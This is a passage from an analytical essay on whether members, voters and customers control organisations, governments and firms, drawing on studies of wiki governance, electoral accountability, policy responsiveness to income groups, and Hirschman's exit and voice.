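For the last two measures, Shaw and Hill describe much larger effects in their text than their coefficients imply. They write that a 1% increase in accounts goes with a 3% increase in administrators' edits and a 5% increase in reversals, and the longer manuscript accepted by the *Journal of Communication* has the same wording. At those rates, doubling the accounts would multiply administrators' edits by about eight and reversals by about 30. But when both quantities are logarithms, a coefficient of 0.025 means that 1% more accounts goes with about 0.025% more edits. The coefficients predict increases of roughly 3% and 5% when the number of accounts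 becomes 2.7 times as large, which is one unit on the logarithmic scale. Shaw and Hill seem to have confused a 1% increase with a one-unit increase.

Shaw and Hill doubt that effects of this size matter much. They note that for a typical wiki, the changes in administrators' edits and reversals are fractions of an edit per week and almost flat over much of the range. One extra reversal every several weeks might not feel like a shift into oligarchy, though research on Wikipedia suggests that a single reversal can discourage a contributor considerably. Shaw and Hill tested only the direction of the change because Michels never said how much oligarchy his law predicts.

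The researchers found similar results in the 300 largest wikis and the 100 largest. As wikis grew, administrators edited the administrative pages significantly more, but non-administrators did not. When the researchers analysed shares instead of totals, the effects were again in the same direction but still small. Doubling the number of accounts raised administrators' share of edits to administrative pages by about 1.5 percentage points, and raised the share of experienced contributors' edits that administrators reversed by roughly a tenth of a percentage point at most. On the wikis that used administrative pages, nobody edited those pages in nearly four weeks out of five, so there was often very little governing for anyone to control.

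The effect on new administrators is larger. On average a wiki added one in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year, and doubling the accounts would reduce that to about nine times in ten years. But the model holds constant the number of people editing that week, while the number of accounts includes everyone who has ever made an edit. If one wiki has twice as many accounts as another but the same number of current editors, much of the difference probably consists of people who have left. It would be unsurprising if the remaining members saw no need for more administrators.

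In practice, a growing wiki usually gains pages and weekly edits as well. In the same model, new administrators are associated with having fewer pages and more weekly edits. If accounts, pages, weekly editors and weekly edits all doubled while the number of administrators stayed the same, the coefficients imply that the odds of adding one would rise by about 10%. This rough calculation from averages suggests that growing wikis did not simply close their leadership to newcomers. Administrators could still become a smaller share of the membership, because appointing them at much the same rate would not keep up with a doubling of contributors.

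Reversals are also an imperfect measure of goal displacement. They show that an administrator overruled a contributor, at least temporarily, but not what the other contributors wanted. An administrator who removes a long account of a minor character may be imposing his own taste, or he may be doing what most of the wiki's contributors would have done if they had noticed it first.

### Who won arguments on Wikipedia?

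The sociologist Piotr Konieczny had come to a different conclusion a few years earlier, in *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009). He studied how Wikipedia's contributors wrote one of its most important policies, which requires articles to rely on published sources, between August 2003 and the end of 2006. About 255 registered editors changed the policy page during that time, but only 81 made substantial changes or took part in disputes over them. He defined power as the ability to make one's edits last, and looked for a small group that consistently won.

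He did not find one. Of the 81, 33 were administrators or later became administrators, although only about one in 3,400 registered users held the post. But they often disagreed with each other, and being an administrator had no statistically significant relation to winning disputes. Editors who had been on Wikipedia longer faced fewer challenges, and those who wrote more on the policy's discussion page won more often when they challenged other people's edits. His models explained between 9% and 28% of the variation in the results, so he concluded that experienced editors had at most a small advantage.

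Some of Konieczny's figures suggest a larger advantage for administrators. Other editors challenged 41% of administrators' edits, compared with 67% of everyone else's. Administrators' reversals survived 31% of challenges, compared with 11% for non-administrators. With only 81 people in the study, a real advantage could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Konieczny was also an administrator, which gave him a detailed understanding of the site but possibly a favourable view of how it worked.

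The page was hard for anyone to change. Editors challenged more than half of the edits, and only about 14% of the challenged edits were still there a week after the dispute ended. Nineteen of the 81 editors only disputed and reversed other people's changes. An entrenched group could get its way on such a page by writing the early rules and blocking later changes, even if it lost some arguments. A study that counts individual victories might miss this.

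Konieczny gives several reasons to expect Wikipedia to resist oligarchy. Its discussions are public and permanently archived, so leaders cannot control what members know. Its administrators are unpaid and spend much of their time writing articles alongside everyone else. He compares them with the officials of the printers' union, who shared their members' devotion to the trade and could easily return to it.

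He also emphasises that dissatisfied editors can leave and take the encyclopedia with them, because its licence lets anyone copy the text and the software. Wikipedia listed more than a hundred of these copies, known as forks, including Citizendium, which Wikipedia's dissatisfied co-founder Larry Sanger started. None had come close to Wikipedia in size or popularity. Editors who leave cannot copy the readers and the other editors, so the threat to leave is weaker than the licence makes it look. It would become much stronger if thousands of people left together.

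Konieczny also reports evidence on the other side. Members had no easy way to recall an administrator, since only the Arbitration Committee, Wikipedia's equivalent of a court, could remove one. In 2005 Wales banned images that Wikipedia had permission to use only for itself or for non-commercial purposes. He and the board of the foundation that runs the site kept a restrictive image policy despite objections from many editors. They reasonably wanted to avoid copyright lawsuits, but this is one of the few cases in this research in which leaders and a large number of members are known to have disagreed, and the leaders prevailed.

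The two studies of wikis are compatible, since Konieczny asked who won arguments over one policy on the largest wiki, while Shaw and Hill asked how hundreds of smaller ones changed as they grew. Together they suggest that online tools make oligarchy milder but don't remove it. They also show that paying leaders little is not enough to prevent oligarchy, because volunteers ran these wikis and a few of them still did a disproportionate share of the governing.

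### Customers with votes

Some organisations give their customers votes as members. Nationwide, a British building society, belongs to its savers and borrowers. In 2024 it bought the bank Virgin Money for about £2.9 billion without a vote of its members, although Virgin Money's shareholders did vote on the sale. A right to elect directors is therefore less useful than it sounds if the directors can make the largest decisions alone.

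Control over nominations also matters. In 2025 members of REI, an American co-operative that sells outdoor equipment, rejected the board's candidates after a union of REI employees campaigned against them. But the board had kept candidates whom the union supported off the ballot, so members could not elect them, even if they preferred them.

Facebook gave its users a vote without making them owners. From 2009 it promised to treat a vote on its policies as binding if more than 30% of active users took part. About 665,000 of some 200 million users voted that April, a turnout of around 0.3%. In December 2012 about 669,000 of roughly a billion users voted, or less than 0.1%. Nearly nine in ten of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing such votes. Facebook made the changes, because a binding result would have required about 450 times as many voters.

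The low turnout would not have surprised Downs. Because the vote was binding only if 30% of users took part, those who ignored it in effect consented to whatever the company decided. Even ten times as many voters in 2009 would not have made the result binding. The company could instead have asked a few thousand randomly chosen users to study the changes and vote, which would have given each of them a much better reason to pay attention.

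Many blockchain organisations, which keep their records and often their rules on a shared digital ledger, attach votes to tokens that people can buy. This is more like shareholder voting than union voting, because people can buy more votes. Large holders have more reason to pay attention, as in Olson's company, but they also have most of the influence, and their interests may differ from those of people who only use the service.

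### When members have kept control

In the most convincing cases, an opposition existed before members needed it. The printers had a second party, and the workers at Strauss's plant had factions based largely on occupation and ethnic background. Members of both groups could compare officeholders with their challengers, and opponents could speak without risking their livelihoods. The construction workers lacked that protection, and caring a lot about their union and attending its meetings did not make up for it.

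Volunteers may not be enough to sustain opposition in a large national organisation. Strauss observes that paid staff matter more than volunteers at the top of American unions, and that opposition becomes extremely difficult when all the staff are subservient to the leadership. To guard against oligarchy, he wants union constitutions to protect some centres of power that are partly independent of the leaders. He thinks public authorities should step in as a last resort if a union ignores its own rules.

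Members also need a vote they can realistically win, on a question that matters, with candidates the leaders have not chosen. Most members do not have to take part, but those who do must be able to change the outcome, which Facebook's users could not.

Size alone does not seem to determine whether an organisation stays democratic. The ITU was large and stayed democratic for decades, while a small collective can easily fall under the influence of a few friends. It is harder to create these conditions where they are absent, because entrenched leaders usually control the rules that would have to change. The ITU's two parties came out of an unusual history. The Californian locals changed only after a crisis and with help from the national union, which often had to replace the leaders itself.

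## How much control do voters have over governments?

In a national election, rival parties choose their own candidates, and a secret ballot protects people who vote against the government. Facebook's users and Strauss's construction workers did not have these advantages. But voters also have a harder job, because a government makes thousands of decisions between elections and each voter must judge them all with one vote.

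### Punishing leaders and choosing them

Voters can use their vote to punish leaders who have behaved badly, which gives leaders a reason to behave well. Or they can use it to choose people who would behave well even if nobody could punish them.

In *The Control of Politicians* (1973), the economist Robert Barro modelled politicians who would like to use their office for their own benefit but hold back because they want voters to re-elect them. A politician in a final term has no such reason to hold back. The political scientist John Ferejohn added, in *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986), that voters see results but not the effort behind them. In his model, voters do best by setting a standard and re-electing only a leader who meets it. A leader can meet a standard that is too low with little effort, and will give up trying if it is too high.

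A stripped-down version shows what this depends on. Let q₁ be the chance of a good result if the leader works hard and q₀ the chance if the leader doesn't. Let c be what the work costs the leader, and W the value of another term. If voters re-elect the leader only after a good result, hard work pays when

**(q₁ − q₀) × W > c**

Suppose hard work raises the chance of a good result from 0.4 to 0.7. For the work to be worthwhile, a leader has to value another term more than about 3.3 times as much as avoiding the work. If results are mostly luck, and hard work raises the chance only from 0.50 to 0.55, the leader has to value another term more than 20 times as much. The incentive to work is weaker here than under the deterrence condition, where a leader who behaved well was safe, because voters sometimes dismiss a leader who worked hard but was unlucky.

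Ferejohn noticed that if each voter judges a leader only by what they personally got, the leader can look after a bare majority and let groups compete to be part of it. He concluded that voters control a leader better when they judge by how the whole country has done.

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) that voters mostly try to pick good leaders, and that this can get in the way of punishing bad conduct. Suppose half of all politicians are competent, and that competent ones produce a good result 70% of the time and incompetent ones 40% of the time. Voters should then think their leader is 64% likely to be competent after a good result and 33% likely after a bad one. An unknown challenger is 50% likely to be competent, so voters should keep the leader after a good result and replace the leader after a bad one, as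 if they were rewarding and punishing performance. But if they have reason to think the challenger is 70% likely to be competent, they will switch even after a good result, and an incumbent who expects this has nothing to gain from working hard.

To punish a leader, voters need to know how things turned out and how much of that the leader caused. To choose between the leader and a challenger, they also need to know something about the challenger, who may have no record. Rational ignorance leaves voters with little of either kind of knowledge, though noticing that prices have doubled takes less effort than comparing two candidates' plans to control inflation.

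### Whose preferences become policy?

One way to test voters' control is to check whether governments do what most people want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether Americans favoured a specific change in federal policy. Gilens and his assistants estimated support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. They then searched news reports and government records to see whether each change took place within four years, and counted how many powerful interest groups and industries were for and against it.

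The two researchers used the person at the 50th income percentile to represent the average citizen and the person at the 90th, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, to represent the economic elite. They first related each group's position to policy separately, then put all three into one model.

| Whose position | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with the other two held constant |
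|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that, with the preferences of the affluent and organised interests held at neutral, a policy change had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or most average citizens wanted it. When support among the affluent rose from 20% to 80%, the chance rose from 18% to 45%. They concluded that average citizens often get what they want, but only because the affluent want it too. Majorities that disagree with economic elites or organised interests "generally lose", they wrote.

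Journalists summed this up as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, which goes further than Gilens and Page did. All three groups together explained only about 7% of the variation in whether proposals became law, so other factors mostly decide the outcome. Barro's and Ferejohn's models also don't require a government to follow the polls. A government could keep prices stable, avoid scandal and deserve re-election while ignoring the polls on many of these proposals. Gilens and Page accept that they could not test this version of democratic control directly, though they doubt that people's later judgements often differ much from the preferences they express in surveys.

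### When the rich and the middle disagree

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien went back to the same data in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017) and counted how often the two income groups wanted different things. Majorities of the rich and the middle were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 questions (89.6%). On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times (53%) and the middle 87 times (47%), a difference small enough that chance could explain it. Bashir (2015) made the same count.

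This is hard to reconcile with "they generally lose", but the count also overstates the middle's influence. Most proposals fail, so whoever opposes a change usually wins, and the middle was the opposing side in 107 of the 185 cases. Proposals passed 37% of the time when the rich wanted them and the middle didn't, but only 26% of the time when the middle wanted them and the rich didn't. If both kinds had passed at the same rate, the middle would have won about 98 times instead of 87.

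Branham and colleagues also brought in the poor, and the breakdown is revealing.

| Income groups with a majority in favour | Proposals | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 546 | 23.8% |
| Poor only | 70 | 18.6% |
| Middle only | 24 | 37.5% |
| Rich only | 91 | 38.5% |
| Poor and middle | 54 | 20.4% |
| Poor and rich | 16 | 31.2% |
| Middle and rich | 97 | 34.0% |
| All three | 881 | 40.0% |

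Proposals that only the rich wanted passed nearly as often as those everyone wanted. Proposals that the poor and the middle wanted but the rich opposed passed no more often than those nobody wanted. Some rows of the table cover few proposals, and the 24 that only the middle favoured passed surprisingly often. But the gap between 38.5% for proposals only the rich wanted and 20.4% for those everyone except the rich wanted is unlikely to be due to chance. Every group's control also seems weak, since support from all three raised the chance of adoption by only 16 percentage points.

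The rich sometimes used their advantage to move policy to the left. A majority of them favoured access to the abortion pill RU-486 while a majority of the middle opposed it, and the policy changed. Of the proposals that the rich got adopted over the middle's objections, Branham and colleagues classified 15 as conservative and eight as liberal. Some of the rest had no clear leaning.

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns offered a reason why middle-income voters do not rebel. Suppose 72% of the middle and 60% of the affluent want more money for schools, while 52% and 40% want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on each policy, but school spending is the more popular policy in both groups. A politician who listened only to the affluent would start with schools, as the middle would also want. Gilens replied that the affluent were twice as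 likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns answered that this comparison rested on 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

Twenty decisions could still matter a great deal if they included a major trade agreement or tax reform. People whose wishes merely happen to match those of the powerful also lack control, and they have no protection if the powerful change their minds.

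### Can these data settle who has influence?

How often a group gets the policies it wants does not show whether it caused them. To measure influence, Gilens and Page had to separate the effects of middle-income and affluent people, who usually wanted the same policies. The correlation between the two groups' support was 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. It was still 0.78 after a correction for errors that the two measures shared.

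Bashir ran a simulation to test how misleading the method could be. He gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, and the method still reported almost no influence in over 20% of trials. Gilens disputed this result with good reason, because Bashir had kept only about 5% of the datasets he generated, and these had unusually weak links between average citizens' preferences and policy. Without either this filter or a second step that also lowered the coefficients, the method made the error in fewer than 1% of trials.

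Enns (2026) raises a newer and more serious objection in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. In his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), Gilens tried to avoid the overlap between groups by looking only at questions on which their support differed by more than 10 points. On those questions, policy seemed to follow the affluent and ignore everyone else. Enns argues that this step created a statistical illusion known as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

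Here is an example with invented figures. Suppose a 20-point rise in support among the poor always raises a proposal's chance of adoption by 10 points. Proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do average 40% support among the poor, and 35% of them pass. Proposals that the poor like more average 60% support among the poor, but only 25% pass because they face more obstacles for some other reason. Someone who pooled all the proposals would see adoption fall from 35% to 25% as support among the poor rose from 40% to 60%, and would conclude that support from the poor had no effect on adoption or even reduced it.

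Enns tested whether this could explain Gilens' result. He simulated a world in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, then applied Gilens' method to it. The estimates were −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data. When Enns allowed for the difference between the two kinds of proposal, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

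That does not show that the poor have influence either. Enns also simulated a world in which politicians ignored the poor entirely, and even the improved method estimated that they had about as much influence as it found in the real data. He concludes that nobody can use these data to tell which income group policy responds to. He similarly doubts the model with all three groups, because its results depend heavily on how much of the overlap one attributes to survey error.

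Among proposals with equal support from the affluent, those the poor liked less than the affluent did had about twice the odds of adoption of those the poor liked more. Enns questions whether this pattern is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people. The pattern would have given this cut a better chance of passing, although 83% of the affluent did not support it. The pattern remains unexplained, but Enns suggests that billionaires, large companies or politicians may be behind it. These surveys could not detect that, because somebody at the 90th percentile has much more in common with a schoolteacher than with a billionaire.

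When Enns treated the public as a single group, public opinion predicted policy about as well as the positions of business groups did. It seems safest to conclude that the general public and organised interests both have some influence, and that nobody has yet measured how the public's influence is divided among income groups.

Wouter Schakel (2021) and Ruben Mathisen (2022) used similar methods in the Netherlands and Norway, and both found that policy followed the affluent more closely than the poor. If they are right, expensive American election campaigns cannot fully explain this pattern, because private money matters much less in Dutch and Norwegian politics. But both restricted some of their analysis to questions on which the groups differed, so Enns' objection applies to them too. The evidence on taxes and spending is more encouraging. Across advanced democracies, middle-class power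 over fiscal policy appears to have remained stable while market incomes became more unequal, and the rich have had little influence on redistribution beyond what they gain when parties that represent them govern.

### Parties and slow change

Party may matter more than income. In *The Party or the Purse?*, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) analysed 49 US Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 and concluded that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent. Senators sided mainly with their own party's supporters, so a poor Democrat with a Democratic senator could be better represented than a rich Democrat with a Republican one.

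Four years is also a short time for judging a government's response. In *Dynamic Democracy* (2022), Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw tracked public opinion and policy in the American states from the 1930s onwards. When a state's public became more liberal or more conservative, its policies moved the same way, but only a little each year, and the changes added up over decades. If a state closed a hypothetical 5% of the remaining gap between policy and opinion each year, it would take about 14 years to halve the original gap.

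Caughey and Warshaw attribute only part of this movement to voters replacing one party with the other. Much of it happened because politicians already in office adjusted, presumably to avoid losing. Barro's model relies on this kind of anticipation, which a count of defeated incumbents would miss. Slow control is still a poor remedy for decisions that are hard to reverse, since people who lose their homes to a bad policy gain little if the state corrects it 15 years later.

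### Do voters punish leaders for the right things?

Achen and Bartels, two American political scientists, think that voters are bad at telling a leader's failures from bad luck. Their best-known example in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) comes from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in July 1916. Tourists abandoned the resorts. That November, President Woodrow Wilson did about three percentage points worse in the beach counties than his earlier results there suggested, although nobody could reasonably have blamed him for the attacks. Achen and Bartels also estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

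Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the shark result in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They collected data on fatal attacks and county election results over more than a century and found no consistent effect on the vote for the president's party. The 1916 result also became weaker when they made other, equally reasonable choices, such as which counties to compare. Achen and Bartels defended their analysis, but one summer in one state is not strong evidence, and the longer record deserves more weight.

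Even if the shark story were true, elections would still give leaders a reason to work hard, though a somewhat weaker one. If disasters got leaders dismissed one time in five, however hard they had worked, hard work in the earlier example would raise the chance of re-election by 24 percentage points instead of 30. For the work to be worthwhile, a leader would have to value another term about 4.2 times as much as avoiding the work, instead of 3.3 times.

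A bias does more harm than random blame, because leaders can learn to exploit it. Achen and Bartels argue that voters judge the economy mainly by its growth shortly before the election, which rewards a government that times a boom well. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters who behave this way punish neglect only once the harm is visible, which is too late if the harm is rare, delayed or too large to recover from.

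### Corrupt mayors in Brazil

Corruption is a fairer test, because voters who learn that a mayor has stolen public money know whom to blame. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery had spent federal funds. It published the reports and sent them to the media. The lottery randomly determined which towns were audited before the October 2004 elections and which afterwards.

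Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared the two groups in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008). Publishing an audit before the election lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points where auditors had reported two violations associated with corruption. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station. Radio also helped mayors whose audits found no such violations, so voters were apparently responding to the findings and not just to the fact of an audit. But many corrupt mayors were still re-elected, which suggests that voters had other concerns, disliked the alternative or already expected their mayor to steal.

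Ferraz and Finan then tested Barro's point about final terms in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011). Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. They found that first-term mayors, who could be re-elected, misappropriated 27% less than second-term mayors, who couldn't. Second-term mayors have already won twice and may be shrewder or more popular, so Ferraz and Finan also compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win again, and still found a difference.

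The possibility of re-election made more difference where courts were less likely to punish corruption and where people had less access to information. This is probably because judges and journalists already restrained second-term mayors in other towns, so elections had less effect there. If so, elections partly substitute for other kinds of accountability, and voters can have some effect on theft without following every transaction.

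### Why did audits do more than leaflets?

These results encouraged campaigners to give voters more information. Thad Dunning and a large team coordinated the Metaketa I trials to test whether this works, and reported the results in *Voter Information Campaigns and Political Accountability* (2019). Independent researchers planned seven randomised trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, India, Mexico and Uganda, and completed all but the Indian one. Shortly before an election, they gave some voters, but not others, facts about how their politicians had performed. The researchers had agreed in advance how to combine the results, so that nobody could report only the most favourable ones.

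On average, the information made no noticeable difference. Voters who received bad news about an incumbent were about as likely to support them as voters who received none, and good news did not help incumbents. Recipients did not generally change their minds about how honest or hard-working their politicians were.

One of the unsuccessful trials took place in Brazil, so the difference cannot simply be that Brazilians care more about corruption. In *Norms versus Action* (2019), Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo describe leaflets that told voters in the state of Pernambuco whether an official audit court had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. The leaflets had no detectable effect on how people voted. Yet in a survey, people said they would heavily punish an imaginary mayor whose accounts had been rejected. Jobs, services and local loyalties seem to have mattered more than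 corruption when they voted on their own mayor.

The federal audits were probably more powerful because everyone heard about them at once. A woman who reads a leaflet at home does not know whether her neighbours have seen it. If she hears the same facts on local radio, she can assume that they heard them too, and the mayor's opponent can campaign on them. Publicity therefore helps with the collective action problem as well as with ignorance. In *Publicising Malfeasance* (2020), Horacio Larreguy, John Marshall and James Snyder found supporting evidence from Mexico, where audit reports of misused funds reduced the vote for the mayor's party more in places with more local broadcasters.

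The Brazilian auditors also had authority that a stranger with a leaflet lacks. They described specific abuses, and prosecutors could act on their findings. Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan later estimated, in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), that an audit reduced subsequent corruption in a municipality by about 8%. They attributed most of that reduction to mayors' fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties. The audits therefore worked partly by informing voters and partly by exposing mayors to penalties that did not depend on voters.

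This evidence doesn't prove that radio and legal authority explain the difference, because nobody tested leaflets and federal audits in the same election. The two sets of results are also closer than they first appear. A fall of seven points for quite serious corruption is a modest effect, and a campaign that reached only some voters with milder news would probably have a smaller one.

### What voters can rely on

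Voters can reliably remove a government that enough of them dislike, as long as the votes are counted honestly. The threat of removal works best on conduct that is easy to understand and trace to one person. For example, voters can more easily punish a mayor who steals the school meals budget than a minister who approves a weak safety rule that does no harm for ten years.

Voters have far less control over individual policies, because they have to accept or reject a party's whole programme. Suppose 70% of voters want tighter rules for some industry, but only 1% would change their vote over the issue. If the industry can spend enough on advertising to shift 2% of the vote, a party that wants to win will side with the industry. The majority doesn't get the rules it wants because it can't vote on them separately. Customers have more control in this respect, because they can stop buying one product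 without giving up everything else they buy.

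## How much control do customers have over firms?

Some economists have thought that buyers control firms more closely than voters control governments. The economist William Hutt popularised the phrase "consumers' sovereignty" in *Economists and the Public* (1936). He meant that people decide what an economy produces by what they buy or refuse to buy. A manufacturer can own the factory and hire the workers, but it will go out of business if nobody buys what it makes.

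In *Human Action* (1949), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises described the market as a democracy in which every penny is a ballot and entrepreneurs take their orders from consumers. He thought it had an advantage over political democracy, because votes for a losing candidate have no direct effect on policy, while every penny people spend has some effect on what firms produce.

John Kenneth Galbraith, an American economist, replied that large firms shape the wants they serve. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), he argued that a company commits huge sums to a new car years before it sells one, so it uses advertising and salesmanship to make sure people want the car when it arrives. If he was right, high sales are weak evidence that customers control firms, just as a landslide election is weaker evidence of public support when the government runs the newspapers.

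Friedrich Hayek had answered an earlier version of this argument in 1961. He pointed out that people learn nearly all their tastes, including their taste for literature, from others, and that no single producer can determine those tastes when so many are trying to influence them. Later evidence on advertising mostly supports Hayek. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman studied 288 brands in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (2021). For a typical brand, doubling its television advertising raised sales by only about 1%, and for more than 80% of the brands an extra dollar of advertising lost money. But most of these brands sold familiar supermarket goods, and advertising may well raise sales more for products people have never tried.

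### How exit and voice work

Customers who know exactly what they want still have to get the firm to notice. Hirschman explains how they do this in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He imagines a firm whose quality has slipped for a reason its managers could fix. Some customers leave, which reduces the firm's revenue, while others stay and complain. Either response leads the managers to look for the cause and a possible remedy.

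Exit helps only if the right number of customers leave. Hirschman thought a firm needed some alert customers, whose departure reveals the fault, and some inert ones, whose continued payments give it time to recover (Flossbach von Storch Research Institute, 2023). Suppose a broadband company's service has become unreliable, and repairs would take six months. The company has 10,000 customers who each pay £20 a month, fixed costs of £150,000 a month, and £90,000 in reserve. Its revenue normally varies by up to 5%, so its managers ignore smaller falls.

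| Customers who leave | Monthly revenue | Monthly profit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | £194,000 | £44,000 | Managers see only a normal fluctuation |
| 1,500 | £170,000 | £20,000 | Managers notice and have time to make repairs |
| 4,000 | £120,000 | −£30,000 | The reserve runs out after three months |

Competition does not always help. Suppose there are three such companies, all equally unreliable. Each loses 1,500 customers a month to the other two but gains 1,500 from them, so its revenue stays at £200,000. Customers switch between the companies 54,000 times a year, and no manager sees a reason to improve. Hirschman worried that rivals who only exchange dissatisfied customers may be worse than a monopoly in one respect, because people who keep hoping for better luck elsewhere don't complain.

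The customers who leave first are often the ones whose complaints would have been most useful. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts how Hirschman came to this idea while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways performed so poorly despite competition from lorries. The railways lost their most vocal critics when businesses with cargo to send, which had the most reason to complain, quickly switched to lorries. The managers did not much mind the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidised the railways. Hirschman thought state schools might suffer in the same way when the parents who cared most about quality moved their children to private ones.

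The broadband company could have this problem too. Suppose only 500 of its customers ever complain, and they are also the quickest to leave. If 400 of them leave, revenue falls by 4%, which the managers ignore. Complaints fall by 80%, which the managers may take as a sign that the service is getting better.

How well customers can control a firm by leaving it depends on the product. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an article on Hirschman's ideas, suggests that this kind of exit may work best in a highly competitive market where firms sell virtually identical goods. A baker who gets a bad batch of flour can buy from another mill. A school or a complicated piece of software can go wrong in many more ways, and its managers need somebody to tell them what the problem is. In later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman described much of the book as an attempt to persuade economists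 that voice, or speaking up, should complement exit and occasionally replace it.

Complaints are more effective if the firm believes the customer might otherwise leave. Hirschman valued loyalty because it keeps customers who could leave from doing so at once, which gives their complaints time to work.

### What makes leaving difficult

Many customers would lose money, time, data or familiar habits by moving to another supplier. Economists call this loss a switching cost, and the higher it is, the worse a firm can treat customers before they leave. If moving would cost a customer £60, counting fees and the value of her time, and a rival's service would be worth £4 a month more to her, she would need 15 months to recover the cost. If she expects to want the service for only a year, she will stay.

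Even small switching costs can protect a firm. In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that about 70% of the six largest energy suppliers' household customers were on expensive default tariffs. They could have saved over £300 by switching, for the same gas and electricity. Some probably did not know this, and others may have expected switching to be more trouble than it was.

Leaving is often harder when a product has network effects, meaning it becomes more useful as more people use it. In January 2021 WhatsApp told its users to accept new privacy terms, and millions of people installed rival messaging apps. WhatsApp postponed the change by about three months and then went ahead. Someone who left alone lost touch with everyone who stayed. Thirty relatives might all prefer another app but stay on WhatsApp because each is waiting for the others to move. Dissatisfied Wikipedia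 editors had much the same difficulty when they copied the encyclopedia but could not bring its readers with them.

Market concentration limits customers' alternatives. Northeastern Global News points out that people who want to boycott Starbucks can easily find another coffee shop in a major city, but elsewhere Starbucks is often the most convenient choice. One company may also own several of the alternatives, so a person who gives up Facebook for Instagram is still a customer of Meta.

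Customers who cannot leave have more reason to complain, but they cannot back up a complaint by threatening to take their business elsewhere. Regulators therefore often try to make leaving easier, for instance by requiring telephone companies to let people keep their numbers when they switch.

### The product and the firm's conduct

Customers have most control over things they can notice and that affect them personally. In April 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its best-known drink with a sweeter one that had done well in taste tests. Customers complained in enormous numbers, and the company brought the old drink back after 79 days. They could taste the difference and buy Pepsi instead, and each wanted the old drink for herself. The collective action problem hardly arose, because anyone who stopped buying the new drink was better off whatever others did.

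Customers have less control over conduct that harms other people, and they sometimes benefit from it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Drivers could not detect this, and some got a cheaper or livelier car as a result. The people who breathed the exhaust were not Volkswagen's customers, so they could not withdraw their business. American regulators made the fraud public in September 2015. The chief executive resigned within a week, and fines, settlements and repairs eventually cost the company more than €30 billion. Yet in 2016 Volkswagen sold a record 10.3 million vehicles and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. Sales might have been higher without the scandal, but regulators and courts, more than customers, held the company to account.

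Some customers will pay for better conduct if they can see it when they buy. For *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (2015), Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira put Fair Trade labels on coffee at random times in 26 American supermarkets. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried the label. But when the price of the cheaper one rose by 9%, its sales fell by 30%, so many of its buyers evidently cared about farmers but not enough to pay the higher price.

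Customers probably find it even harder to control how a firm gains or uses power. A company might lobby against regulation, buy a promising rival or finance a politician without changing its product. Shoppers won't find this on a label, and they may not agree on whether it is wrong.

### Do boycotts work?

Boycott organisers try to overcome these problems by announcing why people are leaving and what would bring them back, so the firm no longer has to guess, and by encouraging everyone to leave at the same time. Most of the demands concern the firm's conduct rather than its product. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), Brayden King, a professor of management, collected 133 boycotts that activists started in the United States against publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. Of these, 23% had religious motives, 13% concerned racial discrimination, and only 9%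 were about problems with a product.

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) had earlier used boycotts from the same period to investigate why some companies give in. According to a summary from King's business school, quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*, 53 of the 144 firms in the sample (37%) conceded. Firms were more likely to concede when the boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had recently declined. A recent fall in sales made no statistically significant difference.

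King thinks reputation matters more than sales because the typical boycott has little effect on sales. He explains in the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* that people often keep buying out of habit from companies they have publicly denounced. Boycotters may also not be the firm's customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, probably didn't eat much fried chicken before.

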